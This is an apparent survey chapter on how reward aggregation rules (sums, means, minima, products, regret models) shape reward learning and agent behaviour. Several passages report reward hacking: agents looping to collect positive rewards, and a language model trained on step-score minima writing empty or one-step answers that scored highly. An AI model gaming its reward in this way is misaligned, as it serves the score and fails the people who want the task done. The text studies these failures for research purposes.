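The effect of the constant shows most clearly in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the adversarial version, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward increases with D. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Positive rewards tend to prolong an episode, which Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call survival bias in *Addressing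 reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, and negative rewards tend to cut it short, which they call termination bias.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give a small example of survival bias. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent turns back once, visiting states 1, 2, 1 and 2 before the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for turning back. With natural logarithms, the positive formula turns these into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more even though the discriminator identifies the wrong move perfectly, because the formula cannot give that move a negative reward.

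The researchers also tried the positive formula on Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward and the episode ends if it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for everything, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same formula failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

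Their remedy was to have the agent enter an absorbing state when an episode finishes, an extra state that leads only to itself. An additional feature marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other. Most methods implicitly set this reward to zero. If the learned reward is r_end per step and the discount factor is γ, finishing is worth γ r_end/(1 − γ), which is 99 times r_end when γ is 0.99. The agent can then learn whether ending an episode is good or bad from whether the expert's episodes end. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks.

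A much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), supports the remedy. The researchers trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones usually meant better behaviour. On these tasks, the positive reward did much better than the others when there was no absorbing state, which suggests that much of its advantage came from its sign. Adding an absorbing state removed this advantage. The researchers call the absorbing state crucial when episode lengths vary.

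It works less well when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested five small grid worlds. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or the lava ends it. The table shows the share of 60 test episodes in which the agent succeeded.

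| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative constant, no learning from the expert | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for an absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Either sign, log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

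A constant penalty per step is enough to solve Empty, where the only way to stop the penalty is to reach the goal. In GoToDoor, it leads the agent to the closest door. The absorbing state does no better there, probably because the agent enters the same state whichever door it opens. If that state has a high value, every door becomes attractive. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the algorithm, which learns only from the agent's current behaviour, so their figures do not measure the original method exactly.

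The reward that can take either sign did best, or tied for best, on every task. The agent gains nothing by looping, because the penalty for each departure from the expert's behaviour cancels the reward for the next correct step. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative even though the formula allows both signs. The agent may then learn to end episodes early.

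The corresponding remedy in learning from comparisons is to include segments in which the task ends early. Knox and colleagues filled the remaining steps of these segments with an absorbing state whose reward was fixed at zero. For example, if the robot leaves the maze after one step, its three-step segment has one real step and two steps in the absorbing state. Adding 2 to the reward for each real step then raises this segment's score by 2 and an unfinished segment's score by 6, so the constant affects the comparison and can be learned from it. This method assumes that judges place no value on the time after the task ends. That may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other work, such as when a kitchen robot finishes the dishes and can start on the laundry.

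### Judging decisions by regret

The regret model of Knox and colleagues takes account of endings without special segments. Let V(s) be the best return that an agent can achieve from state s. In a world without randomness, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(first state) − [sum of rewards + V(last state)].

A segment's regret is the return lost through its decisions. The probability of preferring one segment to another is σ applied to the difference in their regrets, so the segment with lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

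Suppose the maze robot starts ten steps from the exit and earns −1 per step. Three steps towards the exit earn −3 and leave the robot seven steps away, so the regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. Three steps in the wrong direction also earn −3 but leave it thirteen steps away, so the regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. The summed-reward model predicts an even split between the two clips, whereas the regret model predicts that a judge will pick the first with probability σ(6) ≈ 0.998. If every step earned 1 instead, neither clip would contain a mistake, because the robot could still wander forever from either end point, and the regret model would also predict an even split. Under the regret model, equal-length comparisons therefore do carry information about the constant.

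Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the regret model identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour. Comparisons based on summed reward have no such guarantee, partly because trajectories vary in length and partly because outcomes can depend on chance. Suppose that a gamble is equally likely to win or lose, losing gives a reward of −10, and declining gives 0. A judge who never errs and looks only at outcomes prefers winning to declining and declining to losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, although the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Judges who follow the regret model assess the decision rather than its outcome, so their choices show whether the gamble is worth taking.

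Regret predicts human choices modestly better than summed reward does. The 1,812 preferences in the delivery study came from 50 people who had learned the game's true rewards. On held-out data, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.693 for guessing, 0.620 for summed reward and 0.573 for regret. A more flexible model, with separate weights on the value of the first state, the summed reward and the value of the last state, reached 0.548. With the weight on summed reward set to 1, the weights on the first and last state values were −0.53 and 0.94, compared with −1 and 1 under regret. People therefore gave nearly the full weight expected under regret to the value of a drive's last state, but only about half the expected weight to the value of its first.

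The main difficulty is computation. V depends on the reward function the learner is trying to find, so every adjustment to the reward changes V, and computing regret exactly would mean solving the whole task again each time. For the delivery game, the researchers calculated in advance the feature expectations of 70 policies from each state. Combined with the current weights, these give each policy's return, and the highest return approximates V. This is practical on a 10 × 10 grid with a linear reward. For language models, the computation remains a research problem, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023).

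The same work examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes that they sum rewards. The learned function then approximates the optimal advantage, which is the negative of the regret for a single action. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for all others. If the function is exact, an agent can use it as a reward and still behave optimally. But as before, equal-length comparisons do not determine what constant is added to the reward at every step. If this error gives some loop (a path that returns to its starting state) a positive total, the agent can circle for ever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode.

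Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. For each run they compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's score predicted which would do better. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem because adding a constant to every action's score does not change which action scores highest. Including steps in an absorbing state in the comparisons moved the best action's score closer to its correct value of 0, but not all the way.

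The problem also does not arise when a reward model scores a language model's whole answer once, because every total then has one term. It returns when an agent collects a score at each of several turns and can influence how many turns there are. Contrastive preference learning avoids both the constant and the computation needed for V by using the regret model to learn a policy directly from comparisons. It produces no separate reward function, so it does not help a designer who needs to score finished trajectories.

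A designer can also try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to compare drives in the delivery game by summed reward or by regret. Both types of training brought their choices closer to the intended model. When people then judged a new spaceship game, training in summed reward still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to work out and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question without training people helped in some settings but not others.

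### Choosing a rule

If length is part of a trajectory's quality, summing the rewards of its states is the right choice. The comparisons should include trajectories of different lengths, and a linear model needs a feature that equals 1 in every state. Without both, the model cannot learn what an extra step is worth, and a test on trajectories of equal length will not reveal the mistake.

If length is irrelevant to quality, as it may be for two summaries of the same article, a mean is safer. It works better for ranking finished trajectories than for training an agent that controls when it stops. Trajectory A earns 1 in its first step and averages 0.5 overall, so an agent that maximised the mean could stop after one step. After a bad step, an agent could instead raise its mean by adding idle steps. B averages −0.75, but twelve idle steps would raise this to about −0.19. Other rules also depend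 on length. As steps are added, a product of step scores below 1 shrinks, and a minimum can only stay the same or fall.

Both rules need an explicit description of the ending if it matters how or when a trajectory ends. A single "finished" marker is enough if there is only one way to finish, but with several, the model needs separate features for each, so that opening the wrong door is not given the value of opening the right one. A trajectory cut off by a time limit also needs its own marker, because the agent may have been one step from success.

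## What a summary hides about single states

Trajectories A and B of the kitchen robot have the same sums of v (speed) and n (nearness to a person), but their returns are 2 and −3. The table shows that several other aggregation rules also fail to separate them unless the summary includes the product vn.

| Rule | v in A and in B | n in A and in B | vn in A | vn in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
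| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both runs have four steps, so adding the length to the summary does not help tell them apart. A model without vn must give both runs the same score, regardless of the model's size or how many comparisons it trains on. If A and B are equally common, the score with the smallest squared error is −0.5, which is off by 2.5 for both runs. Because the scores are equal, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a judge will pick each run half the time, whereas a judge who follows the true reward picks A 99.3% of the time.

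The discounted sum of n and the change in n from start to end differ between A and B, but only because the robot in B starts near a person. Both quantities would have the same values as in B if the robot had started near that person at a standstill, which is harmless.

The summaries of A and B do not show which features occurred together. Aggregation can also discard the order of states, dilute rare events and misrepresent rewards that are not linear in the features.

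### Features that occur together

Multiplying v by n in each state before aggregating separates A from B, whereas multiplying the sum of v by the sum of n gives 2 × 2 = 4 for both runs. The aggregation rule also matters, because the minimum and the last value of vn are 0 in both runs. The dangerous moment is only one step of B and not its last.

The designer has to know which combinations of features matter or include them all. Ten features form 45 pairs. If some dangers require three conditions at once, such as moving fast near a person while carrying a knife, the designer must also consider 120 triples. Each included combination needs its own weight, and the data must contain enough cases to set it.

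### Order and the final state

Suppose an agent earns a reward for standing in a treasure zone, but only if it has already picked up a key. A summary that records the time spent in each place is the same whether the agent visits the key or the treasure first, even though only the run that visits the key first earns the reward.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, measured how much ignoring order increases prediction error in this task. Their models received the agent's position at each step and one total reward per trajectory, which a program calculated in place of a human judge. The baseline scored each position separately and added up the scores, so it ignored order. Its mean squared error on the total reward was 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three networks with a memory of earlier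 steps.

Other experiments tested different kinds of dependence on the past. In one task, the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step up to step 50 and +1 per step after that. In another, its value depends on how long the agent has spent in a charging zone. A summary can handle such cases if the designer anticipates the dependence and builds the history into the features of each state. For example, "in the treasure zone while holding the key" is a feature of a single step, and summing it over the trajectory gives the right reward.

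The dependence may also come from the judge. Early and colleagues mention the peak–end rule from psychology, under which people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. A summary containing a maximum and a last value would probably predict such a judge's choices better than a sum would.

Final states matter for another reason when judges compare segments instead of finished trajectories. As with the maze robot, two segments can have equal returns even though one ends in a better state. *SP3O* gives an example in which one segment shows an agent approaching a goal and another shows it moving away, with the same average distance from the goal in both. If the distances are 5, 4, 3 in the first and 3, 4, 5 in the second, and the reward at each step is minus the distance, both segments return −12.

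The preference formula in *SP3O* therefore includes an estimate of what the agent will earn from the last state onwards under its current policy. If both agents kept going in the same direction for three more steps, the undiscounted totals would be −15 and −33. The formula assumes only that the judge can extrapolate from the behaviour on screen, whereas the regret model assumes that the judge knows the best available policy.

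More detailed features cannot solve this problem if the model predicts preferences from summed reward, because the two segments have the same true return. Adding the last distance to the summary solves it. Finished trajectories do not have this problem because they have no future to estimate.

### Rare events

Suppose that the kitchen robot moves fast for T steps and is near a person in exactly one of them. It earns 1 in each of the T − 1 safe steps and −4 in the dangerous one, so its mean reward is

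(T − 1 − 4) / T = 1 − 5/T.

The mean reward of a run with the incident is 0 for 5 steps, 0.9 for 50 and 0.99 for 500. A run without the incident has a mean of 1 at any length. With 500 steps, a Bradley–Terry model that uses mean rewards predicts that a judge will prefer the safe run only 50.2% of the time. A judge who sums the rewards would prefer it 99.3% of the time.

A larger weight can compensate at one run length but not at every length. The mean of vn in a 500-step run with one dangerous step is 0.002, so a weight of −2,500 restores the gap of 5 between the runs. The same weight would produce a gap of 500 between a five-step run with one dangerous step and a five-step run with none.

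Summing keeps the gap at 5 for runs of any length, but ordinary variation can hide it. If each step has an independent 50% chance of being fast, the number of fast steps in a 500-step run has a standard deviation of about 11. The return alone then gives little indication of whether an incident occurred. A separate entry for the sum of vn shows exactly whether one did.

The model must still learn how much weight to give this entry. If one run in 1,000 contains an incident, 2,000 comparisons between randomly chosen runs will include only about four incidents, so a designer who cares about incidents has to look for them or stage them in simulation.

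The maximum of vn works like a failure flag. A longer trajectory does not dilute it, but it does not show whether there was one dangerous step or a hundred, and one faulty sensor reading is enough to trigger it. With both the sum and the maximum, a model can distinguish a single incident from repeated ones while still giving the first incident extra weight.

### Rewards that are not linear in the features

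Designers sometimes average the features of a trajectory and apply a reward function to the result, as if the robot had spent the whole run in its average state. The error this causes follows from a standard approximation. Let m be the mean state, which is the list of the features' averages over the trajectory. For a smooth reward function and a state s close to m,

r(s) ≈ r(m) + g·(s − m) + ½ (s − m)ᵀ H (s − m).

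Here g is the list of slopes of r at m, the superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the reward curves. Now average both sides over all states in the trajectory. The deviations s − m average to zero, so the term with the slopes disappears. The average of the last term depends only on H and on C, the covariance matrix of the features within the trajectory:

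mean reward − r(m) ≈ ½ tr(HC)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The diagonal of C contains each feature's variance, and the other entries measure how much two features rise and fall together.

For the reward v − 5vn, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −5 in both off-diagonal entries, so the right-hand side is −5 times the covariance of v and n. The formula is exact because this reward has no terms above second order.

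| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the mean state (0.5, 0.5) | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Covariance of v and n | −0.25 | 0 |
| Correction, −5 × covariance | 1.25 | 0 |
| Mean reward | 0.5 | −0.75 |

In A, the robot is fast only when it is alone, so the covariance between speed and nearness is negative and the mean state looks far worse than the run was. In B, speed and nearness are uncorrelated, and the reward of the mean state happens to be correct.

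The same formula applies to the robot that should stay one metre from people. If its reward at distance d is −(d − 1)², the second derivative is −2, so the correction is minus the variance of the distance. A robot that stays at one metre has a mean reward of 0, while one that alternates between zero and two metres has a mean reward of −1.

Adding variances and covariances to the summary, which takes 55 more entries for ten features, therefore removes most of the error when the reward function curves gently. These entries don't help when the reward has a sharp threshold. If the reward drops suddenly when the robot exceeds a speed limit, the second derivative is zero on both sides of the limit, so the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. Adding a count of the steps above the limit lets the summary capture the drop.

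### What sums, means and maxima can tell apart

Most of the remedies so far transform each state before aggregating. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, show how general this approach is. They prove that any function of a set that ignores the order of its elements has the form

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where φ transforms each element x, Σ adds the results over the set X, and ρ turns the total into the output. Their proof covers elements from a countable collection, meaning one whose members could be listed one by one, such as the four states of the kitchen robot. Xu and colleagues extend it to collections with repeated elements, which trajectories usually have.

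A single number can be enough to record how often each state occurs in a run. Let φ be 1 for a slow step alone, 10 for a slow step near a person, 100 for a fast step alone and 1,000 for a fast step near a person. For runs of up to nine steps, the digits of the total are the counts of the four states. The total is 220 for A and 1,111 for B, and every score that ignores order can be calculated from these digits.

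But φ has to be expressive enough to give different collections different totals. Many networks use a single layer that multiplies the input by weights and replaces negative results with zero. Xu and colleagues prove that, with such a layer, some different collections have the same total for every choice of weights. For example, if one run has speeds of 1 and 3 and another has speeds of 2 and 2, a weight w gives both a total of 4w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 2 from each speed before replacing negative values with zero gives totals of 1 and 0, which separates the runs. Without such a step, the network learns little more than it would from the raw sums.

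Continuous features are harder to summarise. According to Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), packing many real numbers into one requires a φ that jumps abruptly, whereas neural networks compute continuous functions. Their paper, *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, proves that a continuous φ needs at least M outputs to guarantee that the model can represent every continuous, order-blind function of M numbers. For an insulin trajectory with 5,760 blood-glucose readings, the summary would need at least 5,760 entries, so it would be no shorter than the original list. No summary of fixed size can offer this guarantee for trajectories of every length.

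The theorem concerns the worst case, and a reward that is linear in its features still needs only one entry per feature. But Wagstaff and colleagues show that a continuous sum with fewer than M entries cannot exactly reproduce even a function as ordinary as the maximum of M numbers.

Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets*, prove a similar result for aggregation rules: telling apart all collections of n real numbers takes at least n continuous rules. In practice, they combine the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum, and scale each by the number of elements in different ways. Networks with this combination beat several standard designs on artificial graph problems, even when the other networks had more parameters. They also point out that a sum is a mean multiplied by the number of elements. The sums can therefore be calculated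 from a summary that contains the means and the trajectory's length.

With a suitable φ and elements from a countable set, a sum preserves more information than a mean, and a mean preserves more than a maximum. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) proves that, when designers can choose a different network for each graph size, this ranking is strict for graph neural networks, which combine information from each node's neighbours.

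The ranking does not hold for raw continuous features, where *Breaking the Expressive Bottlenecks of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) shows that none of the three rules dominates the others. For example, only the maximum distinguishes the speeds 1 and 3 from 2 and 2, while only the sum and mean distinguish them from 2 and 3.

Experiments on graphs suggest that averaging loses the most information when the number of elements matters. Xu and colleagues classified graphs of Reddit discussions in which every node had the same feature, so averaging removed all the information. Networks that used means scored 50% on a task with two classes and 20% on one with five, no better than guessing. Networks that used sums scored 92.4% and 57.5%. On protein graphs with more informative features, means scored 75.5% and sums scored 76.2%.

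Maxima do better in practice than their place in the ranking suggests. In *When Design Rules Break* (2026), the average accuracy was 0.796 for sums, 0.783 for maxima and 0.534 for means on seven datasets where a neighbour's label reveals a lot about a point's own label. On one dataset, a graph of products that customers buy together, the maximum did as badly as the mean, with an accuracy of 0.373 against 0.829 for the sum. These gaps may differ in size for trajectories, because steps in a trajectory are not neighbours in a graph.

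### A ceiling on prediction

The information missing from a summary sets a limit that no amount of training can overcome. Let R be the true score of a trajectory and Φ its summary vector. The best prediction from Φ, in terms of squared error, is the conditional mean E[R | Φ], which is the average true score of all trajectories with that summary. The variance of the true score splits into two parts:

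Var(R) = Var(E[R | Φ]) + E[Var(R | Φ)]

The first part is the variation between trajectories with different summaries, which a model can predict. The second is the variation among trajectories with the same summary, which it cannot. The largest share of variance that any model of Φ can explain is therefore

ceiling = Var(E[R | Φ]) / Var(R).

The highest possible correlation with the true score is the square root of this ceiling.

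Suppose a dataset contains A, B and C in equal numbers, and the summary consists of the sums of v and n. The true scores are 2, −3 and 4, with a variance of 8.67. The best predictions from the summary are −0.5 for A and B and 4 for C, with a variance of 4.5. Predictions from the summary can therefore explain at most 4.5/8.67, or about 52%, of the variance in the true scores, and their highest possible correlation with those scores is 0.72.

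In a less artificial case, two independent coin tosses decide at each step whether the robot is fast and whether a person is near. With the same summary, the ceiling is 68% for runs of four steps and falls to about 58% for runs of 500. Adding the sum of vn to the summary raises the ceiling to 100% for runs of any length.

The ceiling depends on the trajectories as well as on the summary. If the robot always slows down near people, vn is 0 throughout, so the return equals the sum of v and a model without vn can predict it perfectly. The same model would fail to detect the danger if the robot later rushed past somebody.

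A network can predict reward poorly from a summary even when the summary contains enough information to predict it well. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) trained networks to predict the average reward of short stretches of behaviour from 46 hand-made features, such as the time spent using an item or the average distance from an object. The predictions' correlation with the actual rewards was at most 0.60, or 36% of the variance. They suggest that the features may have lost information, or that the training examples may have been too few or too similar. The most variance that these features could explain is therefore anywhere from 36% upwards. Narrowing this range would require comparing the actual rewards of trajectories with matching features.

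Models that learn from comparisons have a corresponding limit. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study a reward model that scores a representation of each item. They compare its cross-entropy loss with that of a predictor that knows the exact probability of every choice, and prove that the excess is the sum of two terms. The embedding loss arises when items that judges treat differently have the same representation. The agreement cost arises when no single score per item can reproduce the remaining preferences. When A is compared with B, the summary without vn has an embedding loss of about 0.65 and no agreement cost.

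The agreement cost matters when judges disagree with one another. Dong and colleagues describe three answers where the judges as a group prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with a probability of two thirds. No score can match these probabilities, because it would have to fall by log 2 at each comparison and still return to its starting value. A coarse representation that merges the first and third answers hides part of this conflict, which a finer one exposes.

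In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, adding dimensions to the representation reduced the embedding loss but increased the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Adding detail cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a model with a finer representation can ignore the extra detail and reproduce any score based on the coarser one. Where the measured total rose, the likely cause was imperfect fitting.

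### Why a coarse summary can still work better

The best argument for a coarse summary is therefore that it lets a model learn from less data. A model with fewer inputs can fit the judgements in fewer ways, so it needs fewer judgements to find a good fit. Bobu and colleagues give an example with their household robot. From a single demonstration in which a person keeps a cup away from a laptop, a robot that learns from raw states might conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. It can identify the preference much faster if it already has the distance to the laptop as a feature.

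Their experiments support this, with some qualifications. When the robot knew some features and a person taught it a missing one, the reward it learned generalised better than that of a network trained on raw states and the known features. Teaching every feature from scratch also usually beat the network, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator. The advantage depends on having good features. A short list of poor ones limits how accurate the learned reward can be and makes its fit to the data misleading. The earlier comparison of summed and joined features also favoured the smaller input, but differences in scaling made that evidence weak.

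Ignoring order can help a model cope with trajectories longer than those it was trained on. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up sets of at most ten digits and tested them on sets of up to 100. A network that transformed each digit and summed the results was much more accurate than recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. With images of handwritten digits, it failed about as often as expected from its error rate on single digits. If it misreads 1% of digits, the chance of misreading at least one of 50 is about 40%, close to the observed failure rate.

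The task favoured the summing network because the right answer was a sum. Corso and colleagues cite evidence that sums generalise poorly to larger graphs, where repeated summing in successive layers amplifies small differences in size. They replace the number of elements with its logarithm to reduce this effect. A trajectory summary sums only once, but a long trajectory can still produce totals far outside the training data. A linear model applies the same weights to these totals, while a nonlinear model's output may be almost arbitrary.

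## Scoring each step first and combining the scores

A designer can also reverse the order by scoring each state with a step-level model, combining the scores with an aggregation rule, and comparing only the result with the label for the whole trajectory. The order makes no difference if the model is linear and the scores are summed, but it does if the model is nonlinear. For example, a small network that takes the kitchen robot's speed v and nearness n as inputs at each step can learn that the two are dangerous together, so the designer doesn't have to supply the product vn as a feature.

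Since nobody labels single steps, the training procedure has to infer their scores from totals. Let a be the score for a fast step alone, b for a fast step near a person, c for a slow step alone and d for a slow step near a person. Trajectory A, with a return of 2, gives 2a + 2d = 2, and trajectory B, with a return of −3, gives a + b + c + d = −3. Many sets of scores satisfy both equations. Suppose the data also include a run of four slow steps alone, which returns 0, and a run of three fast steps alone and one slow step near a person, which returns 3. The first gives c = 0. The second gives 3a + d = 3, which together with the equation from A means that a = 1 and d = 0. The equation from B then gives b = −4. The four totals determine all four scores because the runs mix the states in different proportions. If every run alternated like A, the data would determine only a + d.

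### Five rules on one list of scores

Most recent work on combining step scores concerns language models that solve maths problems in writing. A process reward model, the usual name for a step-level model of such reasoning, gives each step a score between 0 and 1, often the probability that the step is correct. To choose the best of several solutions, a program must combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose a solution has five steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The table shows its combined score under five rules, first with all five steps and then with the first or third step removed and the other scores unchanged.

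| Rule | All five steps | First step (0.9) deleted | Third step (0.6) deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The geometric mean is the T-th root of the product of T scores. Deleting a step with score s raises the logarithm of the product by −log s, which is positive for any score below 1. The product therefore rises whichever imperfect step disappears. For the geometric mean, the change in the logarithm is

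(m − log s) / (T − 1),

where m is the average logarithm of the original scores. This is positive only if the deleted step scored below the geometric mean. The minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single worst one.

A real process reward model would score the shortened solution again, and the scores of the remaining steps could change. If the first step was necessary and the model detected the gap, it might lower the next step's score from 0.8 to 0.7. The product would then be 0.34, slightly less than before the deletion. Whether a product rewards omissions in practice depends on how well the step-level model detects them.

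Geometric means remove the advantage of short solutions, but a single bad step lowers the score less in a longer solution. If one step in five scores 0.01 and the rest score 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.37. With one such step in fifty, it is 0.82, close to the 0.9 of a solution without the error. The minimum is 0.01 in both cases, but it ignores every step except the worst. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean for problems with diagrams so that every step's reward affects the ranking. Its method moves a step's reward towards neutral when the step relies on a doubtful reading of the image, and the minimum would not reflect most of these adjustments.

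### Deleting a step from real solutions

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how often a missing step changes which solution a program selects. The benchmark uses school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH-500. For each problem, a language model had written a pool of 32 solutions. Zheng copied one, deleted a step that later steps needed, left the final answer intact, and replaced a different solution in the pool with the edited copy. Seven process reward models scored the steps. Each aggregation rule then chose from the same pools using the same step scores, so any difference in the choices came from the rule.

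The selected solution changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by 9.65 percentage points on average (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). The difference was positive for all 14 combinations of scoring model and problem set, ranging from 0.7 to 26.7 points, and was statistically significant for 11. On MATH-500 problems where both rules had first selected a correct solution, the selection changed in 17–22% of cases with the product, depending on difficulty, and in 7–12% with the geometric mean. The selection also changed 10.1 points more often with the product than with the minimum, and 12.7 points more often than with the last step's score.

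A design flaw could have distorted these figures, because the edited copy sometimes replaced the solution that a rule had selected, forcing a change regardless of the copy's score. When Zheng excluded these cases, 4,459 of 4,622 records remained, and the gap between the product and the geometric mean was 9.86 points.

More stable selections did not bring more correct answers. Zheng reports accuracy on the unedited pools for only one scoring model, from the Qwen family. With that model, both rules chose a correct answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, the product chose 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369. The rules may still differ in accuracy, since the data are compatible with an advantage of two percentage points for the product. On MATH-500 they selected different solutions for 216 problems, but for 149 of those both solutions had the right answer. When people compared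 the rules' differing choices from unedited pools, the majority had no preference in 374 of 420 cases. The product's weakness therefore matters most when there is an incentive to leave out steps, as there might be if a language model were trained on the score.

### Which rule finds the best answer

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, compared four rules for combining step scores. Their model scores each step twice, once using the steps before it and once using the steps after it, and a small network sets the weights of the two scores. They tested nine combinations of solution-writing model and scoring model on two sets of maths problems. Across all nine, the selected solution was correct on average for 47.5% of problems with the mean, 47.3% with the minimum, 47.0% with the product and 45.9% with the maximum.

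The maximum did worst in seven of the nine combinations, as expected, because one good step does not make up for an error elsewhere. It did best in one, which used the smallest scoring model. The other three rules never differed by much. Although the mean did slightly better than the minimum, Zhang and colleagues used the minimum in their main experiments because a single mistake invalidates a proof.

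Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared only two rules, multiplying the step scores and using the last step's score alone. They trained a process reward model without correctness labels, using a language model's own estimates of where each solution first goes wrong. When the rules were used to choose the best of eight solutions, their results were within one percentage point of each other on average for each of four language models. The last score can do this well because a process reward model takes all the earlier steps as input when it scores the last one. The last score would be useless for the kitchen robot because its step scores depend only on the current state.

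The choice of rule matters more when an agent trains on the scores. Gadetsky and colleagues trained language models with an approximate minimum of the step scores as the return. Extra steps cannot raise a minimum, so this return creates an incentive to write few steps when the model controls the number. Their results fit this. With a process reward model trained on human step labels, one language model soon produced empty or nonsensical answers that earned high rewards. With the unsupervised reward model, the same language model lasted longer but eventually wrote a single sensible step and stopped. Two other, maths-specialised language models completed training on the unsupervised scores without such a collapse.

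### Trajectories as bags with one label

Multiple instance learning means learning about parts from labels on wholes. The training data consists of bags of instances, with one label per bag. In medical imaging, for example, a bag can be a tissue scan that a pathologist has labelled as diseased, and the instances can be small patches of the scan that nobody has labelled. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. A model scores each instance, a pooling function (or aggregation rule) combines the scores, and training compares the result with the bag's label.

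Early and colleagues brought this framework to reward learning in 2022. Their bags are trajectories, their instances are steps, and each bag's label is its return. Unlike most earlier work, they let the reward for a step depend on what happened before it:

return = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), with h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

h is a memory that the function δ updates at each step. In the key-and-treasure task, h only needs to record whether the agent has the key. The researchers trained recurrent networks to learn both R and δ from the returns alone, without specifying what h should record.

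They tried three designs. The first reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from the final memory. Its reward for step t is the return it predicts for the first t steps minus the return it predicts for the first t − 1. The second design outputs a reward at each step and sums the rewards during training. The third does the same but also passes the current state directly to the output layer, so the memory can specialise in the past.

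In the key task, the first design predicted returns slightly better than the other two. However, its step rewards had a mean squared error of 0.010, close to the 0.011 of the baseline without memory, while the second and third designs had errors of 0.002 and 0.001. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the step scores are right, especially if training never used those scores.

The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and let them see the model's memory, since an agent must know whether it has the key to plan for the treasure. In the hardest task, a lunar lander had to spend 50 steps on its landing pad, then take off again and hover. Among the learned models, only the third design reliably taught agents to hover. Its agents beat those trained with the true rewards and the true hidden information, possibly because the learned rewards guided them more gradually.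 When the researchers swapped labels between trajectories to imitate human error, the third design usually did better than the memoryless baseline with clean labels until at least 30% of its labels were swapped.

### The weakest link

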